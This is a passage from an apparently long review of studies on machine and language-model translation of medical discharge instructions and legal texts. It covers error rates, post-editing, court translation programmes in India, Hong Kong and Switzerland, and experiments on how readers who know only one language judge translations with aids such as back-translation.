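The poster also reports that Google was more likely to mistranslate sentences that told patients when to return to hospital. A patient who misses a warning sign because of such an error may stay at home during an emergency.

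Sentence accuracy rates should be read as cautiously as the Seattle section rates. If each sentence has a 90 per cent chance of being accurate and errors are independent, a sheet of ten sentences has a 65 per cent chance of containing at least one inaccuracy. Most inaccuracies do little damage, however. Kong and colleagues judged that no more than 6 per cent of the instruction sets could cause clinical harm.

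Results for Chinese conflict more than those for any other language. The Seattle machine was clearly inferior, but in the 2026 emergency department study, both Google Translate and GPT-4o were non-inferior on all four scales. That study used 53 real instructions, with the doctors' spelling and grammar mistakes left in. Its limit of 0.5 was looser, but the Seattle machine's Chinese would have failed that limit too, so the difference in limits does not explain the conflict. Better software is one likely explanation. Another is that the human translations came from medical interpreters, whose main skill is speech, and whose translations may have set a lower standard than those of professional translators.

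*Evaluating human-in-the-loop strategies* (Brewster, Tse and colleagues, 2025) covered six languages. Translators, clinicians and family caregivers rated translations of 20 short texts from a children's hospital, including versions GPT-4o produced on 1 December 2024. GPT-4o did worst in Armenian, averaging 2.4 for overall quality against 3.6 for professionals, and also did badly in Somali. Its Chinese and Arabic translations were generally somewhat below the professional standard, and its Spanish translations were comparable to professional ones.

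Bengali does not neatly fit the usual explanation for these differences, which is the amount of training data. Researchers generally class it as a language with little digital text, yet GPT-4o scored 3.6 and the professionals 3.5. A hospital therefore can't predict quality from the size of a language or the amount of text online, and has to test each language it uses. Machine translation fails most consistently in Armenian and Somali. Armenian came last in Taira's test in 2019–20 and again in December 2024, with a different system and different raters.

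### Tests of newer systems

Language models improve quickly, and most of these ratings are already old. *Evaluating Spanish Translations of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (Carreras Tartak, 2026) reports almost perfect scores for Claude Sonnet 3.5, an Anthropic model. Two doctors and two medical interpreters rated its Spanish versions of 100 real instructions from the second half of 2024, and every scale averaged at least 4.8. Only one text received a score as low as 3, because a reviewer objected to *conmoción cerebral* for "concussion". The team decided the term was acceptable.

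These scores are encouraging but probably too high. Every text came from the same model, so raters had no professional translation for comparison. They also had to explain any score of 3 or lower in writing, which gave busy doctors a reason to choose 4. Raters found no unacceptable translations among the 100 texts, but by the formula the true rate could still be as high as about 3 per cent. At that rate, a hospital that issued 10,000 Spanish sheets a year would issue about 300 unacceptable ones.

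On 28 February 2026, Alarifi, Luo and colleagues asked GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and Google's Gemini each to translate five breast imaging reports into Arabic that patients could understand, while keeping every measurement, category and recommendation (*Large Language Model Translation of BI-RADS Breast Imaging Reports into Arabic*, 2026). The reports used BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast scans, on which 2 means benign and 6 means proven cancer. Fifty radiologists then rated the translations without knowing which model had made them.

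Gemini averaged 3.73, DeepSeek 3.54 and GPT-5 3.03, so the newest models did not all get high marks. None of the 15 translations confused the left breast with the right, which would be among the most dangerous errors, but the prompt had specifically told the models to preserve the side. With only 15 translations, the true rate of this error could still be as high as 18 per cent by the same formula, though it is surely much lower.

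The eight rating scales were less informative than their number suggests, because scores for grammar, safety, completeness and the rest rose and fell together almost perfectly. The radiologists seem to have formed one general impression of each model, so a fluent translation with one dangerous error could get a good safety score. GPT-5's low marks may also partly reflect how it simplified the reports, since the models had to rewrite as well as translate. The study had no human version to show what score a good Arabic report would get.

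*Multi-Method Validation of Large Language Model Medical Translation* (Anyaegbuna, Perez Guerrero and colleagues, 2026) tested more languages and some newer models, but without human raters. GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2 translated 22 patient leaflets into eight languages, then translated the results back into English. Software scored how closely each back-translation matched the original in meaning, with a maximum score of 1. Tagalog averaged 0.950 and Haitian Creole 0.955, about the same as Spanish at 0.954.

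This might mean that the gap between languages has nearly closed, or that the measure cannot detect the errors that matter. Anyaegbuna and colleagues acknowledge that such scores can miss an invented dose or the difference between "take" and "do not take". On another automatic measure, which compared the output with professional translations, Tagalog and Haitian Creole did significantly worse. The leaflets were carefully edited texts about vaccines and cancer, available online with professional translations, so the models may have seen some of them in training. Shuffling the sentences made no significant difference in most cases, which is some evidence against memorisation. The researchers say that their data cannot justify relaxing human review.

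### Judged harm and actual harm

Harm ratings from different studies are hard to combine. The Seattle raters found clinically impactful errors in 82 per cent of the machine-translated Vietnamese documents, but the Massachusetts rater found no potentially harmful Vietnamese translations from any tool. Better software and shorter texts may explain part of the difference. The threshold for harm is at least as important, because the Seattle raters counted even a delay in care as clinical impact. Kong's 6 per cent and Seattle's 88 per cent for Chinese documents probably differ for similar reasons. A hospital should check what a study counted as harm before using its percentage.

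Raters also disagree with each other. Brewster and colleagues found agreement between 0.50 and 0.61 for five of their six languages, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The German radiologists in *Fluent but not fail-safe* (Seibold, Leichenich and colleagues, 2026) agreed much less, although they tended to correct the same words. Despite this disagreement, averages over many raters are reasonably stable, unlike one rater's verdict on one document.

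Raters could agree perfectly and still be wrong about how a translation would affect a patient. They have the English beside them and are looking for mistakes, so they may notice errors that the patient would miss. But the patient may have heard the instructions from an interpreter or taken the same drug for years. Raters cannot know this, so their scores could be too high or too low.

Ratings are a practical substitute for counting injuries. Serious harm from a single translated sheet is rare, so a study that counted injuries would need a huge number of patients. Suppose, using invented rates, that one patient in 1,000 comes to serious harm after receiving a professional translation and two in 1,000 after a machine translation. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference, researchers would need about 23,500 patients in each group. They would also have to establish that the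 translation caused the harm, which would be difficult when the patients were already ill. Ratings work well for showing that a system is unfit for a language, but much less well for showing that it is safe.

### Ratings after human editing

Nearly all these studies rated only raw machine output, which a hospital that follows the US health rule would not give to patients when the text requires review. The exception is Brewster and colleagues, who also had professional translators post-edit GPT-4o's drafts. Raters scored the raw, post-edited and professional translations without knowing which was which.

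Editing helped most in the languages the machine translated worst. In Armenian, it raised the average rating for overall quality from 2.4 to 3.9, above the 3.6 for professional translations. The edited versions also scored higher than the professional translations in Bengali and Spanish, and roughly matched them in Arabic, Chinese and Somali. Raters preferred the edited version 46.5 per cent of the time and the professional one 28.4 per cent. Editing took an average of 7.1 minutes per text, compared with 16.8 for translating from scratch.

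This is the best evidence for post-editing in these ratings, and it suggests that a hospital can save time without lowering average quality. The edited versions generally scored as well as the professional translations on harm too, though the scores don't show what proportion of the dangerous errors the editors caught.

GPT-4o's Somali drafts were among its worst, yet editors spent only 3.9 minutes on each Somali text, compared with 9 minutes on each Spanish text, where the drafts were good. The edited Somali scored below the professional version for adequacy and fluency. Armenian editors, who also had poor drafts, took 11.2 minutes per text and produced better results. With so few editors, these differences may reflect the individual editors rather than the languages, but a hospital that sees a similar gap between its Somali and Spanish editing times should investigate the cause.

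## Ratings of translated legal texts

Researchers have rated fewer legal translations than medical ones, and harm is harder for a legal rater to judge. A clinician can say what would probably happen if a patient kept taking a drug, but a mistranslated clause in a lease may have no effect for ten years and then determine who pays for a new roof. In studies of legal translation, researchers therefore mostly ask translators to mark wrong words rather than predict the consequences of the errors.

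### What makes legal wording hard

Many legal terms look like ordinary words. Killman's *Machine translation and legal terminology* gives the example of "complaint". In everyday English, a complaint expresses dissatisfaction. In a US civil case, it is the document a plaintiff files to begin a lawsuit, and in a federal criminal case, it is a document in which an investigator sets out probable cause. Spanish uses *queja* for the everyday sense and *demanda* for the civil document, and needs another term for the criminal one. Software that identified a text only as legal, without distinguishing civil from criminal, could still choose the wrong term.

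Context helps a lot with terms that have both a civil and a criminal sense. If "plaintiff" and "damages" appear nearby, the civil sense is more likely, while "arrest" suggests the criminal one. According to Killman, systems that learn from large collections of text have made significant gains with such terms, especially when the collections resemble the document being translated. He leaves open whether neural systems translate legal terms better than the statistical systems they replaced.

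Context helps less when the other legal system has no equivalent term. "Larceny" in US law is often *hurto* in Spain, but it also covers thefts in which the thief forced a way into a building or vehicle. Spanish law calls these *robo* and generally punishes them more heavily. The sentence "He has a previous conviction for larceny" does not show whether he used force, so neither software nor a translator can choose the correct term from that sentence alone. A translator can look for the court file, or keep the English word and explain it.

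A single word can determine whether a legal clause creates a duty. "The tenant shall repair the roof" creates one, while "the tenant may repair the roof" gives the tenant a choice. In German statutes, *soll* usually means that an authority must act unless the case is unusual, so it is not an exact match for "shall", although it looks like one. "The tenant may not sublet" forbids subletting, but a careless translation could mean that the tenant might not sublet.

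Contracts define terms and then repeat them exactly. If a lease defines "the Premises" as a shop and its cellar, the translation needs to use the same word throughout, because a second word could suggest a different place, perhaps one without the cellar. Writers in many languages avoid repetition as a matter of style, but doing so here makes the translation less accurate. Software that translates one passage at a time may also have no record of the word it used earlier.

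Party names need the same consistency. Software might translate the name of a Spanish company, Construcciones del Norte, as "Northern Construction", which reads well but may not match any company in the register. The labels for the parties are even riskier, because "lessor" and "lessee" differ by only two letters and swapping them in a clause gives each party the other's duties.

### "Leave granted"

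In India's Supreme Court, the phrase "Leave granted" has to be read as a whole. It means that the judges have given permission to appeal. According to Bar and Bench's *‘Leave granted’ became ‘Chutti swikriti’* (2026), Justice KV Viswanathan wanted to see how his first judgment for the Court would read in Hindi. AI software translated its opening words, "Leave granted", as *chutti swikriti*, meaning that somebody's time off had been approved. When the Court gives permission, the case becomes a full appeal that it must decide with reasons, but it can refuse permission without giving any.

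The example rests on the judge's memory, but it seems sound because the judgment was his own and he has told the story at least twice. *Flip side of AI translation?* (Hazarika, 2024) reported an earlier telling in August 2024, with the slightly different Hindi *chutti sweekaar*. LawChakra's *‘Leave Granted’ Becomes ‘Chutti Sweekaar’* reports that he made the remark in a case about Hindi court records, several of which had been inaccurately translated into English. Bar and Bench does not name the software, so the mistake may not have come from the Court's own system.

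"Leave" commonly means time off work in Indian English, but in a court judgment "Leave granted" can mean that permission to appeal has been given. Because the phrase is a complete sentence, software that translates one sentence at a time would have no context for choosing between these meanings. A system that processed the whole judgment could use the later references to petitions and appeals, and a glossary entry for the full phrase would be safer still.

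A litigant who read the Hindi translation would probably be puzzled rather than misled, because nobody expects a court to approve a holiday. The English judgment also remains the authoritative text. "Appeal allowed" is more dangerous. It means the appellant has won, but a literal translation could mean only that the appeal may go ahead, and the litigant would have no reason to doubt it.

### How the Indian court reviews its translations

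Indian trial courts work in regional languages, while the higher courts mainly use English. Many people therefore cannot read the judgments that affect them, according to the Supreme Court's *White Paper on AI* (2025). The Court responded with SUVAS, a translation system trained on legal texts.

In September 2023 the Court asked the High Courts to form panels of translators that included retired judicial officers, according to a message sent to the Delhi District Courts (2023). The Chief Justice wanted about 36,000 judgments in Hindi by 26 November, 75 days after the meeting that discussed the plan. If none had already been translated, meeting the deadline would have required about 480 judgments a day, leaving reviewers little time for each one.

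The Ministry of Law and Justice's *Use of AI for Translation of Judicial Proceedings* (2024) reports that in December 2024 the Court had 36,324 judgments in Hindi and 42,765 translations in 17 other languages, an average of about 2,500 for each of the others. The white paper's statement that SUVAS enabled the translation of about 36,000 judgments into 19 languages in 2023 is easy to misread, because only Hindi had close to that number.

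Retired judicial officers, translators and advocates check the machine's output, and committees of judges monitor the work. A retired judge who reads Hindi is an excellent reviewer for a phrase like "leave granted" because they know both languages and the procedure. The Court pays 100 rupees, a little over one US dollar, for each page of the English original, which rewards reviewers for working quickly. A reviewer who spends 20 minutes comparing a page earns 300 rupees an hour, while one who skims it in five minutes earns 1,200.

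The Court has listed translation accuracy and the need for manual checks among its main difficulties with AI, according to information the government gave the upper house of parliament, the Rajya Sabha (2025). By then, 14 High Courts were also using AI to translate judgments.

The Supreme Court of India's *Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Courts, 2026* (2026), published in June as a draft, would let courts translate judgments and case papers with AI if a person verifies that the translation is accurate and faithful. An officer would have to certify the accuracy of hearing transcripts, but the translation clause does not include this requirement. A more general clause would let the responsible officer skip verifying AI output after recording the reasons in writing, though it is unclear whether this would apply to translations. The Hindi newspaper Jagran (2026) still described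 the rules as a draft on 24 November.

Judges also rely on translations into English when they hear appeals from trial courts that work in regional languages. LiveLaw's *Supreme Court Deplores Poor English Translation Of Trial Court Judgment* (2025) reports that two judges criticised one such translation and said that every word and comma matters in law. A mistake in these translations could do more damage than the "leave granted" error, because judges would be using the translation to decide the appeal.

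### Twenty-seven translators and three systems

*Machine translation for language access in government settings*, published in 2026, is the most relevant comparison for public offices. In the study, 27 professional translators translated US-style "vital documents", the papers people need to use a public service, from English into Spanish. They also rated quality and post-edited machine drafts from two dedicated systems, DeepL and Google Translate, and from the language model GPT-4.

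GPT-4 scored higher for overall quality than either dedicated translation system. Post-edited texts and translations from scratch scored about the same, but post-editing was significantly faster. An office with a long queue of untranslated notices therefore has good reason to give translators a machine draft. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so newer models would probably produce better drafts.

"About the same" is weaker than it sounds, because the result depends on how the study added up errors. The translators marked them with an adapted version of MQM. In the usual version, a minor error costs 1 penalty point, a major error 5 and a critical error 25, and the overall score is

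score = 100 × (1 − penalty points ÷ number of words)

Suppose a 500-word notice gives the wrong deadline for an appeal but is otherwise perfect. With the usual weights, one critical error adds 25 penalty points, and the notice scores 95. A second notice with the right deadline and 25 slightly clumsy phrases also scores 95. A family could lose its benefits because of the first notice, while the second would only be tedious to read. An office that uses such scores should therefore fail any text with a critical error, whatever its total.

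The study measured editing effort with software that logs every keystroke. Researchers call the typing technical effort and the time spent temporal effort. In legal work, a small edit can take a long time. A translator might spend ten minutes establishing that a statute imposes a duty before changing a wrong "may" to "must", and an agency that paid by the number of changes would pay almost nothing for that correction.

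An earlier experiment, Killman and Rodríguez-Castro's *Post-editing vs. translating in the legal context*, had a slightly different result. In it, 26 translators post-edited some English legal texts into Spanish and translated others from scratch. Post-editing improved both quality and speed, and the gain in quality was statistically significant. Perhaps the machine supplied terms that translators would otherwise have looked up or got wrong. Both experiments support post-editing, but only from English into Spanish, one of the language pairs best served by machine translation. Post-editing might save no time in languages where the machine's drafts are poor.

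### Judgments in Hong Kong

Hong Kong has English common law and two official languages, so its courts need judgments in both English and Chinese. For *TransLaw*, Xuan and Kit (2025) collected 344 judgments of the Court of Final Appeal with their professional Chinese translations. They then built a system in which several copies of a language model divide the work. One looks up legal terms in the Department of Justice's glossaries and another translates. Four more check the draft for meaning, terms, citations and style, and send it back for correction until they find no more problems or reach a set limit.

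The researchers tried this arrangement with 13 models. Each model's average on two automatic scores was 15 to 18 points higher than when it worked alone. The weakest model in the full system scored 79.4, while the best model alone, GPT-4o, scored 72.7, so the way of working mattered more than the choice of model. A court could copy part of this cheaply by giving its software a glossary, although the comparison does not separate the glossary's effect from that of the repeated checks.

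Training a model on law was no guarantee of success. Two versions of ChatLaw, a model specialised in law, came 11th and last.

Ten certified legal translators also rated some of the output. Their ratings confirmed that the full system preserved legal meaning better, though human experts wrote more natural Chinese.

An earlier Hong Kong study, *Solving the Unsolvable* (2025), tested whether a similar system did better when a person rather than software marked the errors in its drafts. The version with human marking scored 1.75 per cent lower for legal meaning and very slightly higher for style. These differences are too small to show that the software was a better reviewer, and the person only marked errors for an otherwise automated system. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that any human step will improve a legal translation.

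### Statutes in Switzerland

*SwiLTra-Bench* (Niklaus, Merane and colleagues, 2025) contains more than 180,000 matching passages from Swiss laws, court press releases and headnotes (short summaries of leading decisions) in German, French, Italian, Romansh and English. Software based on GPT-4o marked the errors in each model's translations and scored the translations out of 100.

OpenAI's o1 scored highest, with 93.5 for headnotes and 91.1 for laws. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 88.7 and 85.7. MADLAD-400, a dedicated translation system, almost matched Claude on laws with 85.1 but scored 80.5 on headnotes. Human experts agreed more about laws than about headnotes. Statutes are repetitive and use standard phrases, while a headnote condenses a long argument into a sentence or two, which probably makes both errors and disagreement more likely.

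The o1 model scored only 64.6 on press releases. The models had to translate each release as a whole rather than passage by passage, and a longer text has more places for errors, so the low score does not show that press releases are harder to translate than laws.

Translations out of English scored worse than those out of German, French or Italian. The English versions of Swiss laws are themselves translations with no legal force, and the lawyers on the team found them less precise. A foreign firm using software to translate a Swiss statute would therefore do better to start from the German, French or Italian text than from the English one.

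Both the Swiss and the Hong Kong tests avoid the "larceny" problem. A Swiss statute has the same legal effect in German and in French, and the official translators settled the matching terms long ago. Hong Kong's glossary provides matching terms for English and Chinese. High scores on these tests are evidence that models can use established terms, but little evidence of how well they would translate a Swiss contract that a company wants to enforce in Texas. The Swiss laws are also online in several languages, so models may have seen the official translations during training.

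### Contracts and the choice of score

Contracts between private parties are less public than laws and judgments, and studies of them tend to be small. Dogru (2025) tested Google Translate, GPT-4o, o1-preview and two systems that ran GPT-4o in several rounds. Each translated a legal contract and some news writing from English into Spanish, Catalan and Turkish, and experts rated the translations for adequacy and fluency. Turkish is a useful inclusion because its grammar is very unlike that of English. But a system could do well on one contract because it happened to handle that contract's defined terms, and then fail on the next.

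The scoring method can also change which system ranks highest. *Large language models "ad referendum"* (2024) compared two language models with Google Translate on legal texts in four language pairs. Google generally did better on automatic scores, but professional translators rated the language models, especially GPT-4, as about equal or slightly better. The language models may have lost points on the automatic scores for harmless differences in wording. But the exact word can matter for a defined term, so the human ratings are less conclusive here than they would be for most kinds of text. A translator who reads a passage in isolation may accept a synonym that the contract does not allow.

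### Wording and legal effect

A few tests come closer to measuring the effect of a legal translation. For *Do Small Models Use the Law You Give Them?* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 translated legal questions in a Bangla and English test based on the law of Bangladesh. Two Google models then judged whether the recorded answer was still correct after translation. One judged it correct for 168 of 177 questions, and the other for 175 of 176.

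The two judge models differed much more in their ratings of severity. The newer one flagged major or critical errors in 25 questions (14.1 per cent), and the older one in three (1.7 per cent). The newer model also rated most of the errors it flagged as leaving the answer intact. It may have detected more errors or applied too strict a standard, and only a lawyer who reads Bangla and English could determine which. An error rate from a single automatic judge is therefore a poor basis for trusting a legal translation.

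A different weakness of human raters is that they may not know both legal systems. The raters in the Hong Kong study and the 27-translator study were translators. They can see that "larceny" has become *hurto* but may not know how a Spanish judge would treat the conviction. A Spanish lawyer would know that, but might not know what the American court had meant. Legal studies seldom use lawyers from both systems as raters, probably because lawyers are expensive and hard to recruit.

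A better test would give the original contract to lawyers in one country and the translation to lawyers in the other, and ask them all the same questions, such as who has to repair the roof, by when, and what the other side can do if they don't. Different answers could expose an error even where the wording looked faithful. But lawyers also disagree about contracts in their own language, so the researchers would need several lawyers to read the original to measure how much of the disagreement came from the translation.

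## Experiments with readers who know only one of the two languages

Most raters in the medical and legal studies could read both languages, but doctors and patients can usually read only one. Several experiments have tested how well such readers can tell a safe translation from a dangerous one, and which aids help them.

### Sixty-five doctors and 28 sentences

Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation*, recruited 65 doctors who spoke English but no Chinese. The researchers used Google Translate to translate 28 sentences from real emergency department discharge instructions into Chinese. They favoured complicated sentences and words with several meanings, so errors were much more common than in an ordinary discharge sheet. Three bilingual doctors judged 15 of the translations adequate and 13 inadequate, and rated nine as carrying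 at least a moderate clinical risk, including one that was life-threatening.

Each participant first saw the English sentence and its Chinese translation with no help. They decided whether to give the translation to a patient who read only Chinese, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The researchers asked them to ignore the risk of lawsuits and to assume that an interpreter had already gone over the sentence with the patient.

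The doctors then judged the same sentences again with one of two aids, assigned at random. Thirty-five doctors saw a back-translation, also by Google Translate. The other 30 saw the output of quality estimation software, which rated the translation as consistent with the source, retaining most of its meaning, or missing significant parts.

The main measure was confidence-weighted accuracy. A right decision adds the doctor's confidence divided by five to the score, and a wrong one subtracts the same amount, so a confident mistake lowers the score more than a hesitant one. The average lies between −1 and 1, and the published figures appear to be this average multiplied by 100. The doctors' average rose from 11.2 to 19.6 with quality estimation and from 7.9 to 8.6 with back-translation, though the back-translation difference could easily be due to chance.

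The results for the riskiest sentences suggest the opposite. The table shows the percentage of doctors who made the right decision on six of these sentences.

| Subject of the sentence | Risk of the translation | With back-translation | With quality estimation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why the patient fainted | Moderate | 80 | 23 |
| Drinking enough fluids | Moderate | 89 | 40 |
| A painkiller that causes drowsiness | Moderate | 71 | 43 |
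| Surgeons draining a knee | High | 91 | 37 |
| Doses of two antibiotics | High | 94 | 53 |
| Epilepsy drugs | Life-threatening | 97 | 80 |

The quality estimation software gave its lowest rating to only two of the nine risky translations. It rated two others as consistent with the source and the remaining five, including both high-risk ones, as retaining most of the meaning. It did give the life-threatening translation its lowest rating, and most doctors who saw that rating withheld the sentence. That translation was visibly garbled, because the English prescribed a week of clonazepam as a "bridge", meaning a short course to cover a gap in treatment, and the Chinese combined the drug's name and "bridge" into a nonsensical phrase.

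Quality estimation scored higher overall because it helped doctors more with the adequate translations. The overall score gives equal weight to withholding a good sentence and handing over a dangerous one. A hospital would rarely weight them equally, especially if an interpreter has already explained the instructions and the patient loses only the written reminder. Back-translation was the better aid in this experiment for a sheet that lists drugs and doses, despite its lower overall score.

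The doctors' own opinions were a poor guide. Those who used quality estimation rated their confidence in it at 2.6 out of 5. Those who saw back-translations rated their confidence in Google Translate at 1.6, perhaps because they had just read its mistakes in English. When asked what they would like instead, the doctors most wanted a simple verdict on whether the translation was correct, an explanation of where the errors were, and medical categories of error.

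The translation and quality estimation systems in this experiment are now old, and newer ones would probably make fewer mistakes.

### How a back-translation misleads

Back-translation runs the text through the software twice, and an error in the second translation can hide one in the first. Google's Spanish version of the kidney instruction meant "keep the medication". Suppose the verb was *mantenga*, from *mantener*, which can also mean "hold", as in holding down a button. Software could then translate the sentence back into English as "Hold the kidney medicine". The doctor would see exactly what they wrote and give the patient the mistranslated instruction.

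Back-translation can also suggest an error that isn't in the translation. One sentence in the doctors' experiment told a patient that they had been in hospital because they lost consciousness after getting an IV. Translated into Chinese and back, it became "You are in the hospital because you lose consciousness after the vein injection." The Chinese sentence marks the loss of consciousness as completed, but Chinese verbs have no tense, so the software had to choose one for the English. A doctor reading the English might wrongly think the Chinese described someone who kept passing out.

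Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *AskQE*, expect false alarms to be the main problem with back-translation. They argue that a good translation system is unlikely to hide an existing error when it translates the text back, and that at worst it will add new errors and make users too cautious. This is probably right for most sentences, but ambiguous English words like "hold" are an exception, because a wrong translation of "hold" can still be translated back as "hold", which hides the error.

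Back-translating with a different system, which seems an obvious precaution, made little difference to average similarity scores in a study by Anyaegbuna and colleagues. They compared 1,550 back-translations by the model that had made the translation with back-translations by other models. The average similarity to the original was 0.950 with the same model and 0.949 with a different one. Using the same model therefore did not generally inflate the scores, though a single hidden error in a whole leaflet, such as a mistranslated "hold", would barely change such an average.

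Back-translation can also reassure people without improving the translation. In *Backtranslation Feedback Improves User Confidence in MT, Not Quality* (Zouhar, Novák and colleagues, 2021), 52 English speakers wrote customer queries, such as a special request to a hotel, for translation into Czech or Estonian, and could reword their English as often as they liked. Seeing a back-translation raised their confidence by about 0.6 points on a five-point scale, but native speakers' ratings of the translations showed no significant improvement in quality.

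Rewording the English sometimes improved the Czech translation. The system translated "English" in "I teach my son English" as the Czech word for an Englishman, and one participant fixed this by adding "language" after "English". But when another participant changed "has expired" to "out of date" in a sentence about an ID, the Czech became ungrammatical and suggested that the card was obsolete.

The results of the two experiments are compatible. The customer queries already averaged about 4.2 out of 5 for quality, which left little room for improvement, and an average is a poor measure of rare, serious errors. Zouhar and colleagues also tested people's ability to repair a translation, whereas the doctors only had to reject one. Someone who knows no Czech may notice that something is wrong without knowing how to correct it.

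### Four aids compared

Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *Should I Share this Translation?*, compared back-translation with three other aids. They showed 20 English sentences of COVID-19 guidance, with Spanish translations, to 72 Americans who knew little or no Spanish. Participants decided whether each translation was safe to share with a Spanish-speaking neighbour or needed a bilingual reviewer first. Bilingual annotators had rated ten of the translations safe and ten unsafe. The researchers had used a language model to plant most of the errors.

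Everyone decided first without help and then again with one aid:

- Highlighting marked suspected errors in the Spanish.
- An explanation from a language model described the quality of the translation in one or two sentences.
- A back-translation showed what Google Translate made of the Spanish in English.
- A question table listed questions about the English sentence, with one answer taken from the original and another from the back-translation.

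The software coloured the answers in the question table to show whether they matched. For the kidney instruction, the question might be what to do with the medicine, with "stop taking it" in one column and "keep taking it" in the other.

The table gives the percentage of right decisions.

| Aid | All sentences, before | All sentences, with aid | Unsafe translations, with aid | Safe translations, with aid |
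|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highlighting | 59.3 | 64.7 | 54.6 | 75.3 |
| Explanation | 63.4 | 69.3 | 68.1 | 70.9 |
| Back-translation | 60.3 | 71.6 | 62.2 | 80.5 |
| Question table | 65.9 | 76.5 | 68.7 | 84.8 |

Every aid except highlighting significantly improved decisions. The question table had the best final results, but its group also started highest. Back-translation produced a slightly larger gain, 11.3 percentage points compared with 10.6 for the question table, and the difference between their final results could be due to chance. The question table also depends on a back-translation, so it will not show errors that the back-translation hides.

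Highlighting failed because it marked words in Spanish, which the participants could not read. One complained, "I can't even judge how wrong/right the error detection is."

Explanations helped participants catch nearly as many unsafe translations as the question table did, but they also led participants to change right answers to wrong ones in 13.3 per cent of cases, compared with 7.2 per cent for back-translation. Participants still rated explanations as helpful as the other two successful aids. The doctors in the earlier experiment had asked for similar help, a verdict and the location of the errors, but the aids closest to that request did worst in this one.

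Back-translation sometimes gave false reassurance here too. Of 180 decisions about unsafe translations, it led people to switch from sharing to withholding in 37 and from withholding to sharing in 16.

Even with the question table, participants would have shared about three in ten unsafe translations. Half the translations in the experiment were unsafe, far more than a hospital would normally see. If only ten in 100 were unsafe and people made decisions at the same rates, users of the question table would stop about seven of the ten but also send about 14 good translations for review, so two-thirds of the reviewer's work would be unnecessary. People without an aid would stop about five unsafe translations and send 24 good ones for review. People who rarely see an error might also stop looking carefully.

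The question table would take time to read because it averaged 2.65 questions per sentence, or about 53 for a sheet of 20 sentences. A hospital could show the doctor only the questions whose answers differ, though some of these would be false alarms. The experiment also used Spanish, in which an English speaker can recognise numbers and many medical words. An English speaker would find far fewer clues in Chinese, and nobody has shown that the gains would be as large there.

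### Highlights and warnings

Highlighting looks more useful when the reader understands the marked text. In *Measuring Users' Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration*, Han, Balepur and colleagues (2026) gave 45 people written English translations of recorded French. Participants chose which sentences to send to a professional so that software could correctly answer a question about the passage. They earned points if the software answered correctly but lost some for each sentence they sent.

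With errors highlighted in the English, the software answered 70 per cent of the questions correctly, compared with 64.6 per cent without any aid. But the average score fell from 46.9 to 38.5, because participants often sent whatever the software had highlighted for review. This could be acceptable in a hospital, where an unnecessary review usually does much less harm than a missed dosing error. Highlights in real use would probably be less accurate, because the researchers' software had access to a correct English version of the French when it looked for errors.

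Practice helped participants with intermediate or fluent French get better at choosing which sentences to send. The 13 participants with only basic French mostly learned to send more sentences. A doctor who knows no Somali may likewise use translation software for years without learning where its Somali translations go wrong.

The simplest aid is a general warning that software makes mistakes, which US health officials recommend for translations that don't require review. Mehandru and colleagues gave every doctor such a warning before the first round, and the doctors still averaged only about 8 to 11 out of 100. The warning's effect is unknown because there was no comparison group without it, but the doctors could not have used it to work out which of the 28 sentences to withhold.

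Carpuat and colleagues describe research in which people judged identical translations differently depending on whether they were labeled as human or machine work. A machine translation label might make patients more careful, or it might make them distrust a correct instruction.

### Museum visitors and a lost item

Unlike the doctors and the neighbours, who all knew the source language, a patient or a judge reading a translated letter knows only the target language. *Toward Machine Translation Literacy* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied such readers at a language museum in Washington, D.C. It analysed responses from 452 visitors, of whom 63 knew no Spanish, 353 knew some and 36 knew it well.

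The visitors helped a fictional Spanish speaker retrace her steps to find a lost item. They saw four of her messages in Spanish with English translations, and for each one they chose which of two photographs showed the place she meant. They also rated the translation and their own confidence, and then learned whether they had chosen correctly. The first and last translations were accurate. The middle two contained one of three kinds of error, assigned at random:

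- Clumsy wording that did not affect the choice, such as "bristle instrument" for a string instrument.
- A wrong meaning that did not affect the choice.
- A wrong meaning that pointed to the wrong photograph.

One misleading translation turned a Spanish sentence meaning that she had stepped on letters and signs in many languages into "Write letters and signs of many languages". The Spanish matched a photograph of a decorated floor, but the English fitted a wall of sticky notes.

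Visitors who knew Spanish well noticed all three kinds of error. Those who knew some Spanish noticed clumsy wording but not wrong meanings. Those who knew no Spanish noticed neither. The clumsy wording was visible in the English alone, though, and other English speakers had spotted it when the researchers tested the materials. Perhaps these visitors expected a translation to sound odd and made allowances for it.

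The misleading translations led visitors with little or no Spanish to choose the wrong photograph more often. In the researchers' statistical model, such an error cut the odds of a correct choice to about a ninth of the odds with an accurate translation. If 90 per cent of readers would choose correctly with an accurate translation, about 50 per cent would do so with a misleading one. Visitors with good Spanish did about equally well whatever the error, but there were only 36 of them, or roughly 12 for each kind of error, so the study could have missed a moderate effect.

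There was no significant difference in confidence between visitors misled by errors and those given a good translation. Xiao and colleagues conclude that people without Spanish often relied on the translation because they had no other way to decide, even if they were not convinced it was right. Visitors who had met misleading errors were more likely to say they had compared the English with the Spanish, but this did not help those who could not read Spanish.

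Knowing "some Spanish" therefore gave little protection against serious errors. This is a reason for caution when a nurse or lawyer with school Spanish offers to look over a translation, because they may correct awkward phrases but miss a wrong instruction.

### Fluency and trust

In *Fluency Over Adequacy*, Martindale and Carpuat (2018) describe one of the earlier experiments in which clumsy wording lowered trust more than wrong meaning did. In *Machine Translation Believability*, Martindale, Duh and Carpuat use "believability" to mean how likely a translation seems to match the source to someone who cannot read the source. "Anti-tank missile" as a translation of ibuprofen has low believability, while "keep taking the medicine" has high believability.

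The museum visitors' trust followed a slightly different pattern. On a five-point scale, their willingness to use the software again averaged 2.81 after clumsy wording, 2.90 after misleading errors and 3.00 after harmless wrong meanings. The last figure was significantly higher than the other two, but only by a small amount. So wrong meanings lowered trust when they led to a wrong answer.

But the researchers told the visitors after every choice whether they had made a mistake. A patient who keeps taking the kidney drug gets no such feedback, and may rely on the software again for the next prescription.

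Most aids that help a doctor would not help this patient. Ki and colleagues point out that back-translation is unsuitable for someone who reads only the target language. For example, a judge who reads only English would gain nothing from seeing the English translation of a Dari letter translated back into Dari.

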